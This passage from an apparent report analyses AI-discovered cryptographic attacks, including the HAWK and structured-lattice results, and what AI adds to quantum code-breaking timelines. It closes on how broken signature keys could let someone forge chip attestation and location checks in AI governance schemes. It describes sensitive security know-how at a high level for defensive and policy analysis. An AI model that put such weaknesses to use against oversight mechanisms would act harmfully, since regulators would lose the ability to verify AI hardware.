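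The table includes further results that Anthropic announced in the same post. The company had not yet published their details.

| Scheme | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, challenge size | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸, code runs in hours |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ input pairs, 2⁸⁶ work | Fewer than 2³⁰ inputs, under an hour on a desktop |
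| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2⁷⁰ input pairs, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical key recovery, cost not given |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | Not given | Not given | Gains of less than ten times |

The LEA result is the most striking improvement because it turns an impossible attack into one that a desktop computer can finish, though the attack still doesn't cover 11 of the cipher's rounds. Gains were modest on AES, SHA-1 and Salsa20, which cryptographers have studied for two decades or more. This suggests that long scrutiny also protects schemes against attacks found by AI, although gains were similarly small on Poseidon, which is much newer.

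The lattice problem behind ML-KEM dates from 2005, so it has had far more scrutiny than the one behind HAWK. In November, Anthropic published its models' findings on the ML-KEM problem.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. It had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The results came from unreleased Claude models. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who obtained an early copy, wrote that the main result seemed to come entirely from prompting Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). This was his impression from reading the work, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than the log of prompts that Anthropic published for AES.

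The most prominent paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain versions of learning with errors (LWE). In this problem, an attacker knows a set of equations with slightly wrong right-hand sides and has to find the secret numbers that satisfy them approximately. All arithmetic uses remainders. Take the secret pair (3, 7) and remainders after division by 17. Two correct equations are:

5 × 3 + 8 × 7 = 3

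2 × 3 + 11 × 7 = 15

The public key would list 4 and 14 on the right instead of 3 and 15, each off by one. Solving these altered equations exactly gives (0, 9), which is far from the secret. An attacker can try every pair when there are only two unknowns, but no known method is fast enough when there are hundreds. The problem is equivalent to finding the lattice point closest to a given point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

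In plain LWE, the coefficients on the left are all random, and the lattice is unstructured. ML-KEM arranges them in 256-by-256 blocks. The first row of a block determines the other rows, which are shifted copies of it with some signs reversed. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, uses a two-by-two arrangement of these blocks, so its coefficients depend on 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. This makes the scheme much faster and its keys smaller. This version of the problem is called Module-LWE, and the version with a single block is called Ring-LWE.

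The repetition within the blocks is the extra algebraic structure that attackers might exploit. Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure with a quantum computer. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), it solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm offers no advantage without the structure. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not.

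### Why it loses to known attacks at real key sizes

"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the cost grows with the size of the problem, n. Polynomial cost grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential cost has n itself in the exponent, as in 2^(n/2). Quasi-polynomial cost lies between them and has the form:

2^((log n)^c)

Here c is a constant greater than 1. Because log n grows slowly, a quasi-polynomial algorithm is always faster than an exponential one when n is large enough. The formula does not give the value of n at which this happens.

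The table compares two made-up algorithms, one exponential and one quasi-polynomial with c = 4. The numbers illustrate the principle and are not estimates for Anthropic's algorithm.

| Size n | Exponential cost, 2^(n/2) | Quasi-polynomial cost, 2^((log₂ n)⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^4,096 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^65,536 |
| 262,144 | 2^131,072 | 2^104,976 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 | 2^160,000 |

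At n = 256, the quasi-polynomial algorithm is far slower than the other algorithm. It matches the other's speed only when n is several hundred times larger, and at that size neither could finish in a feasible time.

The result also depends on how a scheme of this kind is strengthened. A designer can enlarge the blocks, which raises n, or add more of them, which raises the rank k. The quasi-polynomial growth applies when n rises, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, which summarizes the CIRG statement. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and raise k. For example, k is 2 in ML-KEM-512 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. The finding therefore disproves an assumption about raising n, which the standards do not do.

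The attack needs far too many operations to be practical against the parameters in use. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped to write the CIRG statement, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the lowest security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST chose the lowest level of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The new attack therefore needs more operations than the old ones by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰. By comparison, an attack on an elliptic curve takes about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates in Google's design.

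Lyubashevsky's figure of 2<sup>1000</sup>, which has 302 digits, counts operations. Some websites lost the superscript and printed "21000", as in Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The NPR article also applies the number to qubits. Readers who took it for 21,000 might have thought of a machine hardly bigger than Oratomic's.

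IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, take slightly less than exponential time and build on an OpenAI result in complexity theory. It gives no estimate of how much computation they would need at real key sizes. As with Anthropic's algorithm, and for the same reason, a slightly better growth rate does not necessarily make an attack faster at those sizes.

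### The review group's statement

CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry who announced the group on the Sunday before the release. In their statement, they call the scale of the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only at sizes too large ever to use. They consider the attack important asymptotically, because if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum attacks would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

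The group also expects others to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether the improvements will make any real system easier to break. Outside experts differ mainly on this point. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Scott Aaronson told NPR he was concerned that the finding points to a weakness that technology will eventually be able to exploit, given how fast AI is making discoveries in mathematics.

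Ordinary refinement of the lattice attack would not be enough to prove Aaronson right. Estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 6,500 (roughly 2¹³) between 2009 and 2025. The lattice attack would have to use at least 2⁸⁷⁰ times less computation just to match the existing attacks on ML-KEM-512, which are themselves far from feasible. A threat to the standards would therefore require a new idea, such as a way to exploit the blocks when n stays at 256. Nobody can rule that out, and models sometimes find ideas that experts have missed, as the July results showed. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and called the result "a limited signal" of future weaknesses. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

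Some panel members have a stake in the answer. Lyubashevsky's employer, IBM, helped develop the algorithms behind both standards. But Anthropic, which had little to gain from playing down its own discovery, reached the same conclusion. So did Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Keegan Ryan, who found the bugs in Google's proof code. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) states that the attack algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

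CIRG recommends that organizations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a delay would leave them relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. It advises them to use the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages systems whose individual schemes can be replaced quickly, and hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Within days, the US National Security Agency and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had also urged a fast move, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*.

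The group also asked AI companies to disclose what they tried to break, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each. A model's failure to find an attack is evidence of security only if outsiders know how thorough the search was.

The disclosure went less smoothly than the one in July, when Anthropic told HAWK's designers a month in advance and then released everything at once. This time, rumors that the internet had been broken spread for days before the papers came out. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left it to outsiders like him to assure people that their cryptocurrencies were safe. However, reviewers had two weeks to work with the drafts, so a considered statement was ready on the day of publication.

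### Unstructured lattices and the proofs in Lean

The other three papers are better news for defenders. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. The first kind of result, called a reduction, shows that problem A is at least as hard as problem B because a fast method for A would also give a fast method for B. Cryptographers use reductions to link the problem behind a scheme to older problems that have resisted attack for longer.

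Anthropic reported that these papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that they strengthen the theory. It regards the papers, together with the models' failure to find better attacks, as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. The failure to find attacks is the weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot easily judge how much effort went into the search.

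Unstructured lattices require larger keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of this kind, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest version, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. Most websites could tolerate the difference, but it is a problem for small chips and slow links. HQC, another fallback, avoids lattices altogether by using error-correcting codes for ordinary data, and NIST has already picked it as a backup for key exchange. For signatures, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake argued in The Block that the result supports Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely only on hash functions.

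Anthropic also published formal versions of its main claims in Lean 4, according to Root.cz. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument written in a precise language. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions. Reviewers then don't have to check the steps themselves, but they still have to check that the definitions and the final statement describe the problem they care about.

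A proof that Lean accepts can also leave the practical question open. Mallory Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. For example, a theorem about growth as n increases does not give a figure for ML-KEM-512, so cryptographers have to work that out separately. They also cannot test a quantum attack by running it, a difficulty Ryan raised in comments reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

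### Human claims and the cost of checking them

Several human researchers have also claimed fast quantum attacks on lattices. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced one that would have undermined many of the schemes NIST was then considering. Experts took eight days to find the error in his attack, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

In May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed to break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and others by extending an earlier quantum attack. Thomas Espitau, who co-wrote a paper on HAWK that Luo cited, objected that the method produces a single algebraic element, whereas the problem requires a short vector made of several such elements. He also said Luo's section on HAWK credited the cited paper with a result it does not contain.

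The most serious claim came that summer from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 algorithm had helped inspire Shor's. He posted a draft with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each a superposition of two numbers, x and x + d, and must find d. The gap d is the same in every state, but x is random and changes from one state to the next. Measuring a state reveals only x or x + d, so subtracting the results from two states does not generally give d.

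Researchers have known since the early 2000s that a fast solution would also solve standard lattice problems. *Beyond LWE* (2026) works out the consequences in detail. With such a solution, quantum computers could find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice in polynomial time, for some degrees of approximation. They could also solve LWE, within limits that depend on how good the solver is. Unlike Anthropic's algorithm, this method would work on unstructured lattices, so switching to FrodoKEM would not protect against it.

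Work on structured lattices made the problem more important. Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng of Télécom Paris proved that Module-LWE and a structured variant of the dihedral coset problem are equivalent for quantum computers, so a fast quantum algorithm for either would give one for the other. PostQuantum's *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) contrasts this narrow, peer-reviewed result with Simon's draft, whose proofs were only sketches.

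Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then answered Simon with a no-go theorem, a proof that an approach like his cannot work. They knew of no repair that would meaningfully get around it, but they did not rule one out. Simon added a note in response on October 7 and posted a revised draft the next day. The three had not withdrawn their theorem, and neither side had described a practical attack on ML-KEM.

| Claim | Found by | What reviewers had to work with | Time spent checking |
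|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | Claude | Code that recovers keys | Within the 60 hours of the project |
| Attack on 7-round AES | Claude | A written attack, too costly to run | Nearly a month for two people |
| Structured-lattice algorithm | Claude | Papers, with main claims in Lean | Two weeks before release |
| Lattice algorithm of 2024 | Chen | A written proof | Eight days to find the error |
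| Dihedral coset algorithm | Simon | Sketched proofs | Over two months, still in dispute |

The time needed to check a claim depends more on the form of the evidence than on whether a person or a model made the claim. Anthropic expects that human researchers will soon struggle to check cryptographic results as fast as models generate them, as has already happened with software bugs. Runnable code and Lean proofs move much of that work to whoever makes the claim. Running code can't confirm a quantum attack that no current machine can run, so formal proof is the better safeguard for the claims that matter most to post-quantum cryptography.

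## How far AI could bring the date forward

Decoders, calibration, circuits and error-correcting codes affect different parts of a code-breaking machine. One way to compare AI's contributions to them is by how much sooner each contribution would let engineers build the machine.

A deliberately simple model is enough for this. Suppose the largest quantum computer has 1,000 usable qubits today and the number doubles every year. An attack becomes possible when the machine reaches the number of physical qubits that the attack needs:

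years = log(qubits needed / qubits today) / log(yearly growth factor)

An attack that needs one million qubits is then about 10 years away, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. An attack that needs 100,000 is about 6.6 years away. A tenfold cut in the requirement therefore brings the attack forward by about 3.3 years, while the 14% that AlphaQubit would save on Willow brings it forward by less than three months. These figures illustrate the relative size of the two effects and do not predict a date.

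### What each gain is worth

The table applies the formula to the main cases, on the assumption that the whole machine shrinks in the same proportion as the part that improved. The last two rows, included for comparison, do not depend on AI.

| Improvement | Physical qubits saved | Time saved if qubits double yearly | Time saved if they triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit instead of the best matching decoder, on Willow | 14% | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
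| The same advantage on hardware with a Λ of 10 | 4% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Google's reinforcement learning, at a Λ of 10 | 4% to 6% | 3 to 5 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Rapids instead of union-find, surface code | 62% | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Oratomic's AI-assisted memory code, upper limit | 80% | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Halving Willow's physical error rate | 68% | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| Gidney's 2025 redesign of the RSA attack | 95% | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |

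The rows for a Λ of 10 are more relevant than the first row, because the superconducting attack designs assume hardware about that good. On such hardware, better decoding and better calibration each save a few weeks.

The two larger AI gains are measured against weak alternatives. Rapids saves 1.4 years only if union-find is the best conventional decoder that can keep up with the chip. If engineers could make correlated matching fast enough, a learned decoder would save only about 7% of the qubits, or five weeks. The figure for Oratomic's code assumes that the team would otherwise have stored its data in the much less dense code it used for the processor.

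Better circuits have little effect in this model. AlphaTensor-Quantum matched Gidney's adder without improving on it, and the public contest roughly halved the run time of an elliptic-curve attack but left the size of the machine about the same. Yet run time can determine whether an attack is useful. According to Physics World, half of Google's 18-minute computation depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish within nine minutes of seeing a Bitcoin transaction, just inside the ten-minute limit. If the contest's 12-minute attack splits the same way, the second half would take about six minutes, leaving a wider margin.

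### Error rates, starting points and hardware types

The model also leaves out error rates. With qubits as good as Willow's were in 2024, an active logical qubit would need nearly ten times as many physical qubits as in Gidney's design. That alone would add more than three years.

The starting figure of 1,000 is about right for the raw size of the largest machines. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the best machines of 2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. But which qubits count as "usable" is a matter of judgment. If we start from Willow's 105 qubits, one million is 13 years away instead of 10. If we start from Caltech's array of 6,100 atoms, the balanced Oratomic design is only one year away, although nobody has yet computed with that array.

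Different types of hardware also improve at different rates, and an advance on one may not help another. Ostrovsky points out that Oratomic's design does not reduce what a superconducting machine needs. The 2.3 years it saves therefore bring the date forward only if neutral-atom machines are the first that can break public-key encryption. Umesh Vazirani, a quantum computing researcher at Berkeley, told Ostrovsky's magazine that the "million-dollar question" is which type will be easiest to build.

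The growth rate is the most important assumption. If the number of usable qubits tripled every year instead of doubling, one million would be 6.3 years away instead of 10. That saves 3.7 years, more than a tenfold cut in the requirement would save. But growth may not be steady. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn against assuming gradual progress, because progress depends on overcoming particular barriers to scaling. For example, a team can spend years at one size and then advance quickly once it has solved a wiring problem.

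### Faster design with the same building time

AI has so far helped mostly with design and operation, while much of the remaining time will go into building. If ten years of work remain, three on design and seven on building, AI that makes design five times faster would cut design to 0.6 years and the total to 7.6. Even instant design would leave seven years of building. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

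The result is the same if design and building alternate, with a new round of design after each generation of chips. AI shortens the design part of every cycle, but the team still has to wait for the next chip. Building 1.5 times faster would save 2.3 years, almost as much as designing five times faster.

However, a good design can also reduce how much there is to build, which this argument leaves out. Doubling every year for seven years multiplies the number of qubits by 128. If AI found a design that needed a tenth as many, the building phase would shrink to 3.7 years and the total to 4.3 years. The argument is therefore strong if AI only delivers the same designs sooner, but much weaker if designs that need far fewer qubits remain to be found.

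Few such savings may remain for neutral atoms. The densest codes that Physics World mentions store one logical qubit in two data qubits. At that rate, 1,200 logical qubits need 2,400 atoms, plus more for parity checks, computation and magic states. Oratomic's smallest design uses 9,739 atoms, so these codes could reduce the number at most fourfold, which would bring the date forward by two years in the model.

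Superconducting machines have more room for cuts in qubit count. Going from Google's half a million qubits to 10,000 would be a fiftyfold cut, which would bring the date forward by 5.6 years, and the machine would be much faster than one built from atoms. But codes that dense need connections between distant qubits, which most superconducting chips lack. Hengyun Zhou, the MIT physicist, told Physics World that other platforms might gain such connections on a timescale of more than ten years. The largest remaining design saving therefore depends on hardware progress.

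### What limits the builders

Each type of hardware has its own bottleneck. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, described them in the latest expert survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. According to Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review with the same title as the survey, Coish named lost photons for machines that compute with light, the quality of links between parts for superconducting machines, and slow operation for neutral atoms. But he considered these limits mainly engineering problems and expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

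Builders of superconducting machines will probably have to divide them into linked modules because of limits on cooling and wiring. The chips work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and every control cable brings some heat into the refrigerator, so builders cannot get from a hundred qubits to half a million by adding cables and cooling in proportion. A poor link introduces errors where two modules have to work together.

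Fabrication also gets harder with size. If each qubit has a 99.9% chance of working, a chip with 100 qubits is flawless about 90% of the time, and one with 10,000 qubits about once in 22,000 attempts. Error-correcting codes can work around a few broken qubits, though they then protect less well against errors. Builders still have to make defects much rarer or assemble the machine from small tested pieces.

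The main constraints on atom-based machines are lasers and time. More traps need more laser light, and every gate needs beams that stay on frequency and on target. Slow operation also slows development, because each full rehearsal of Oratomic's balanced attack takes 264 days. If a fault appears only in the eighth month, engineers have to wait that long to discover it, however quickly an AI system can then suggest a repair.

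AI already helps control and operate quantum computers. QuEra's automatic laser recovery and the calibration agents in Beijing do work that would otherwise have to wait for a specialist. But AlphaQubit, the calibration agents and Google's reinforcement learning all worked on chips that people had already designed and fabricated, and better control software does not make the next chip larger.

Money is another limit, and AI may ease it indirectly. Investors valued Oratomic at $5.5 billion about six months after it published a design that AI had helped to create. More money lets companies try several approaches at once and buy more equipment, which could raise the growth rate in the model. It's hard to say how much of the investment was due to the AI-assisted code. Google announced its own neutral-atom program a few days before Oratomic's paper appeared and told Ostrovsky that it had been assessing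 the technology for years.

### What would have happened without AI

Gidney's 2025 estimate saved more than any of the AI-assisted results in the table. Ivezic traces it to a paper by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that cut the logical qubits needed to factor an RSA-2048 key to 1,730. Gidney then worked out the design of a complete machine. Ivezic's account mentions no AI in either step. Someone may have used AI for small tasks such as writing code, but the main ideas are credited to human authors.

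Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen repeatedly, from one billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and one million in 2025. They fell by a factor of about 1.75 a year in the first period and 1.65 in the second, though the 2012 estimate uses different hardware assumptions. If the requirement kept falling by a factor of 1.65 a year while the number of usable qubits doubled every year, an attack that needs one million qubits today would become possible in 5.8 years instead of 10. Ordinary research would therefore bring the date forward by about four years without any contribution from AI.

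AI's effect should be measured by how much it adds to that trend. At the same pace, researchers would take about three years to achieve a fivefold reduction, the upper limit for Oratomic's memory code. Robert Huang believes his team would have given up without AI, which suggests a long delay for that team at least. But other researchers described even denser codes within weeks, so the field as a whole might have lost only a few months without AI.

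An earlier discovery leads to an earlier machine only if it changes what builders make or attracts funding for the machine. If they need until the early 2030s to run 10,000 atoms reliably, a code found in 2028 would serve them almost as well as one found in 2026. This is a good reason to treat the 2.3 years in the table as a generous upper limit.

Popular accounts sometimes credit AI with work that people did first. BeInCrypto's *5 Quantum Q-Day Takeaways From Top Crypto Security Experts* states in a headline that AI rebuilt Google's secret circuit. ("Q-Day" commonly means the day when a quantum computer can break deployed encryption.) Schrottenloher had published comparable circuits before the contest's AI agents improved on them. AI's measurable contribution in this case was to halve the run time.

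### Where researchers disagree

Huang and Dolev Bluvstein, both at Oratomic, think AI's effect is large. Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that people who understand the results would conclude that a code-breaking machine is coming, and that the world is not prepared. Their project is the best evidence for this view, but it is only one case.

Others see AI as one tool among many. John Preskill, who worked on the same paper, gives people the main credit. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, describe AI as "already a useful tool to design and build quantum computers," but spend most of their essay on what quantum computers could do for AI. Hartmut Neven's view carries some weight because he leads Google's quantum laboratory and has seen AI's benefits first-hand, and he does not present them as a shortcut.

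Jeff Thompson doubts the hardware assumptions behind Oratomic's designs, and Maria Violaris doubts those behind the faster one. They object that most of the work remains after a code has been designed, which is another form of the serial bottleneck, though neither denies that AI can find good codes.

These views differ mainly on whether design or building is holding the field back, and experiments could help settle the question. If neutral-atom teams soon run hundreds of qubits for a million rounds, as Mark Saffman of Infleqtion has asked them to, the remaining obstacles would look more like ones that better designs can remove. Several years without such a result would support Thompson's view.

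### Expert forecasts

The Global Risk Institute has surveyed experts every year since 2019. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gives 26 experts' average estimate of the chance that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one that can factor an RSA-2048 key in under 24 hours, will exist by a given date. The estimate is 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. The averages are ranges because the experts chose among broad bands, one of which runs from 30% to 70%, and the result depends on how one interprets the bands. The ten-year range in the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* was 19% to 34%.

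The increase is hard to interpret. Ivezic notes that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26, so a few people choosing a different band can shift the average noticeably. None of the 26 is based in China. The experts answered before the elliptic-curve estimates of March 2026 appeared, and the survey had no question about elliptic curves, which are the easier target.

According to Ivezic, the experts surveyed were more optimistic because of Willow, progress with atoms and ions, and the work of Gidney and of Chevignard's team. Ivezic does not list AI among their reasons. The AI decoder AlphaQubit contributed to Willow's best figures, but Willow was also below threshold with a matching decoder. The survey therefore gives little support to the claim that AI has already brought the date forward.

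The experts' estimates can be used to express a time saving as a probability. They rise by 4 to 5 percentage points a year between the 10-year and 15-year marks, so moving the whole schedule forward by one year would add roughly that much to the ten-year probability. Saving 2.3 years, the upper limit for Oratomic's code, would add about 10 points, and saving three weeks with a better decoder would add about a quarter of a point.

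Other forecasts cover a wide range:

- *Quantum Horizon* is more cautious than the survey, with a chance of about one in six by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.
- Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on the quantum threat to blockchains, has a baseline of 2033, with 2030 as its optimistic scenario and 2042 as its pessimistic one.
- Justin Drake, the Ethereum researcher, puts the chance at 10% by 2032, according to The Week's *‘Q-Day’ could be cybersecurity’s Armageddon*.

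The Week also reports that Google believes the day could come as soon as 2029. According to Ostrovsky, 2029 is the date by which Google aims to have secured its own systems, which is different from the date it expects an attack.

Consultants and trade publications name AI as a cause more readily. PwC's *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) attributes the falling resource estimates to better algorithms and error correction, "with help from AI." That description fits Oratomic's work but not Gidney's. Chugani (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Quantum Cryptography*, argues that AI speeds up both attackers' progress and defenders' move to post-quantum cryptography. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* suggests that AI might bring the date forward, for example by making error correction more efficient, but does not estimate by how much. Its sources are mostly people whose companies sell security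 products or advice.

### Could AI break RSA without a quantum computer?

These estimates would matter much less if AI found a fast way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers. In late November 2026, many people believed this had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces part of the rumor to Scott Aaronson, who wrote on his blog that he had heard many reports of a fast factoring method at one or both of the leading AI labs, and later struck the comment through. Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard something similar.

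The rumor was wrong about the result Anthropic was about to publish, which concerned lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) calls the claims about RSA false. *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, in The Straits Times, reports that no lab had publicly claimed to have broken RSA.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a statement about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use," quoted in Alspach's *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (2026). AI companies had disclosed the discoveries privately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice work. The official would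 not name the companies, and the affected systems are not publicly known. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA added that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

The warning therefore has some real basis, but that could be anything from a flaw in one old scheme to a first step against a major one. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka mevcut şifreleme sistemlerini tehdit ediyor* describes it as a theoretical method against widely used encryption that has not yet succeeded. The NSA does not claim that much in the passages of its statement that Alspach quotes.

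Publicly reported progress on factoring is much more modest. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number, a computation that took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) adds that Claude coordinated the computing capacity and that the project used no new algorithm.

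The best known method for large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. To factor a number N, it takes roughly this many steps:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or 300 days on the same chips. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, or roughly a billion years. These figures are rough because the formula ignores smaller terms, but they show why the September result was no threat to current RSA keys. They do suggest a risk to 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Newsroom America also reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, under human supervision, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

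Elliptic curves are even harder for an ordinary computer to break. The best general attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and nobody has found a counterpart to the number field sieve for such curves. A breakthrough in factoring would not necessarily help break them.

### Fifty years of failed attempts

Spiropulu and Neven argue that AI on ordinary computers will not be able to factor large numbers efficiently, because people have tried for about fifty years and failed. They add that the computing power needed to train and run such a system would grow exponentially with the length of the number.

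The second point applies to a neural network that learns to factor from examples. The more serious possibility is that a model discovers a new algorithm, as a mathematician would. The algorithm would run as an ordinary program, so the difficulty of training a network to factor would not matter.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. People's failure to find a fast method is evidence that it is, but it reflects only the ideas and working hours they had. Specialists can overlook an attack that their own tools allow, as happened with HAWK. However, Claude gained little on AES and SHA-1, which have had decades of scrutiny, and RSA has had at least as much.

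Recent mathematics weakens the argument further. The Straits Times mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, by a mathematician working with Claude. If the proof holds up, AI will have helped solve a problem that had been open three times as long as factoring. Tom's Hardware reports, however, that none of the year's famous AI-assisted proofs had yet been verified. The comparison is also imperfect, because most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and so hoped that a proof existed, whereas a fast factoring algorithm may not exist.

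For the same reason, speed alone is not enough. Trying more things faster does not help much against a computation that takes a billion years, so AI would have to supply a new idea. That weakens the argument of Rob Forbes, a security executive at the IT supplier SHI, who told Alspach that with AI working at machine speed and scale, "I don't necessarily need quantum."

The idea would not have to be as powerful as Shor's algorithm, though. A version of the number field sieve for numbers of a special form has a constant of about 1.53, compared with 1.92 for the general version. If someone achieved the lower constant for every number, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 50 years instead of a billion on the chips used in September. A cluster fifty times larger could then do it in about a year, so an improvement that theorists would consider modest would end the use of RSA-2048.

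Even a small chance of such a discovery matters compared with the other gains. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of breaking RSA on ordinary computers within ten years, independently of progress in quantum hardware. That would raise the chance that RSA is broken in that time by about 3 percentage points above the survey's 28% to 49%. A quantum computer would have to arrive seven to nine months earlier to have the same effect, which is several times more than the time better decoding and calibration would together save on good hardware.

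## The time left to secure AI governance hardware

A few months more or less hardly matter for software that its maker can update over the internet, but they can matter for AI chips, which may keep the same cryptographic keys for their whole life. Many proposals for governing AI rely on those keys to let a regulator, customer or treaty partner check remotely which chip is running and what software is on it.

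### Where AI governance relies on signatures

AI chips already use digital signatures for firmware and attestation, and researchers have proposed using them to check a chip's location and use:

- Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The maker signs every release, and startup code in the chip's read-only memory runs a release only if its signature fits a public key fixed in the chip. That key and the startup code are the hardware root of trust.
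- Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of its firmware. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer, and a certificate signed by the maker shows that the chip's key is genuine.
- In a location check, a server at a known place sends a similar challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away.
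- To check use, a chip could sign records of the computations it has run, or it could run only with a license that a regulator signs and renews every few months.

If these signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, anyone who can compute private keys from public ones can defeat all four. In a location check, for example, a computer near the server could answer for a chip in another country, and the timing would look right. The maker's keys are the most valuable target because an attacker could use them to sign firmware that misreports what a chip is doing, or to issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

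A verifier can limit the damage by keeping its own list of every chip's public key, so that a forged certificate alone cannot add a fake chip. The attacker would then have to break each chip's key separately. For 10,000 chips, that would take more than 7,000 years on Oratomic's 264-day machine, but only 125 days on Google's 18-minute one. A public list of firmware fingerprints would help against forged releases, as long as the read-only code takes the fingerprint. Browsers already do something similar for websites. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* explains that public logs of certificates make it hard to use a broken key unnoticed.

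### Recorded secrets and forged signatures

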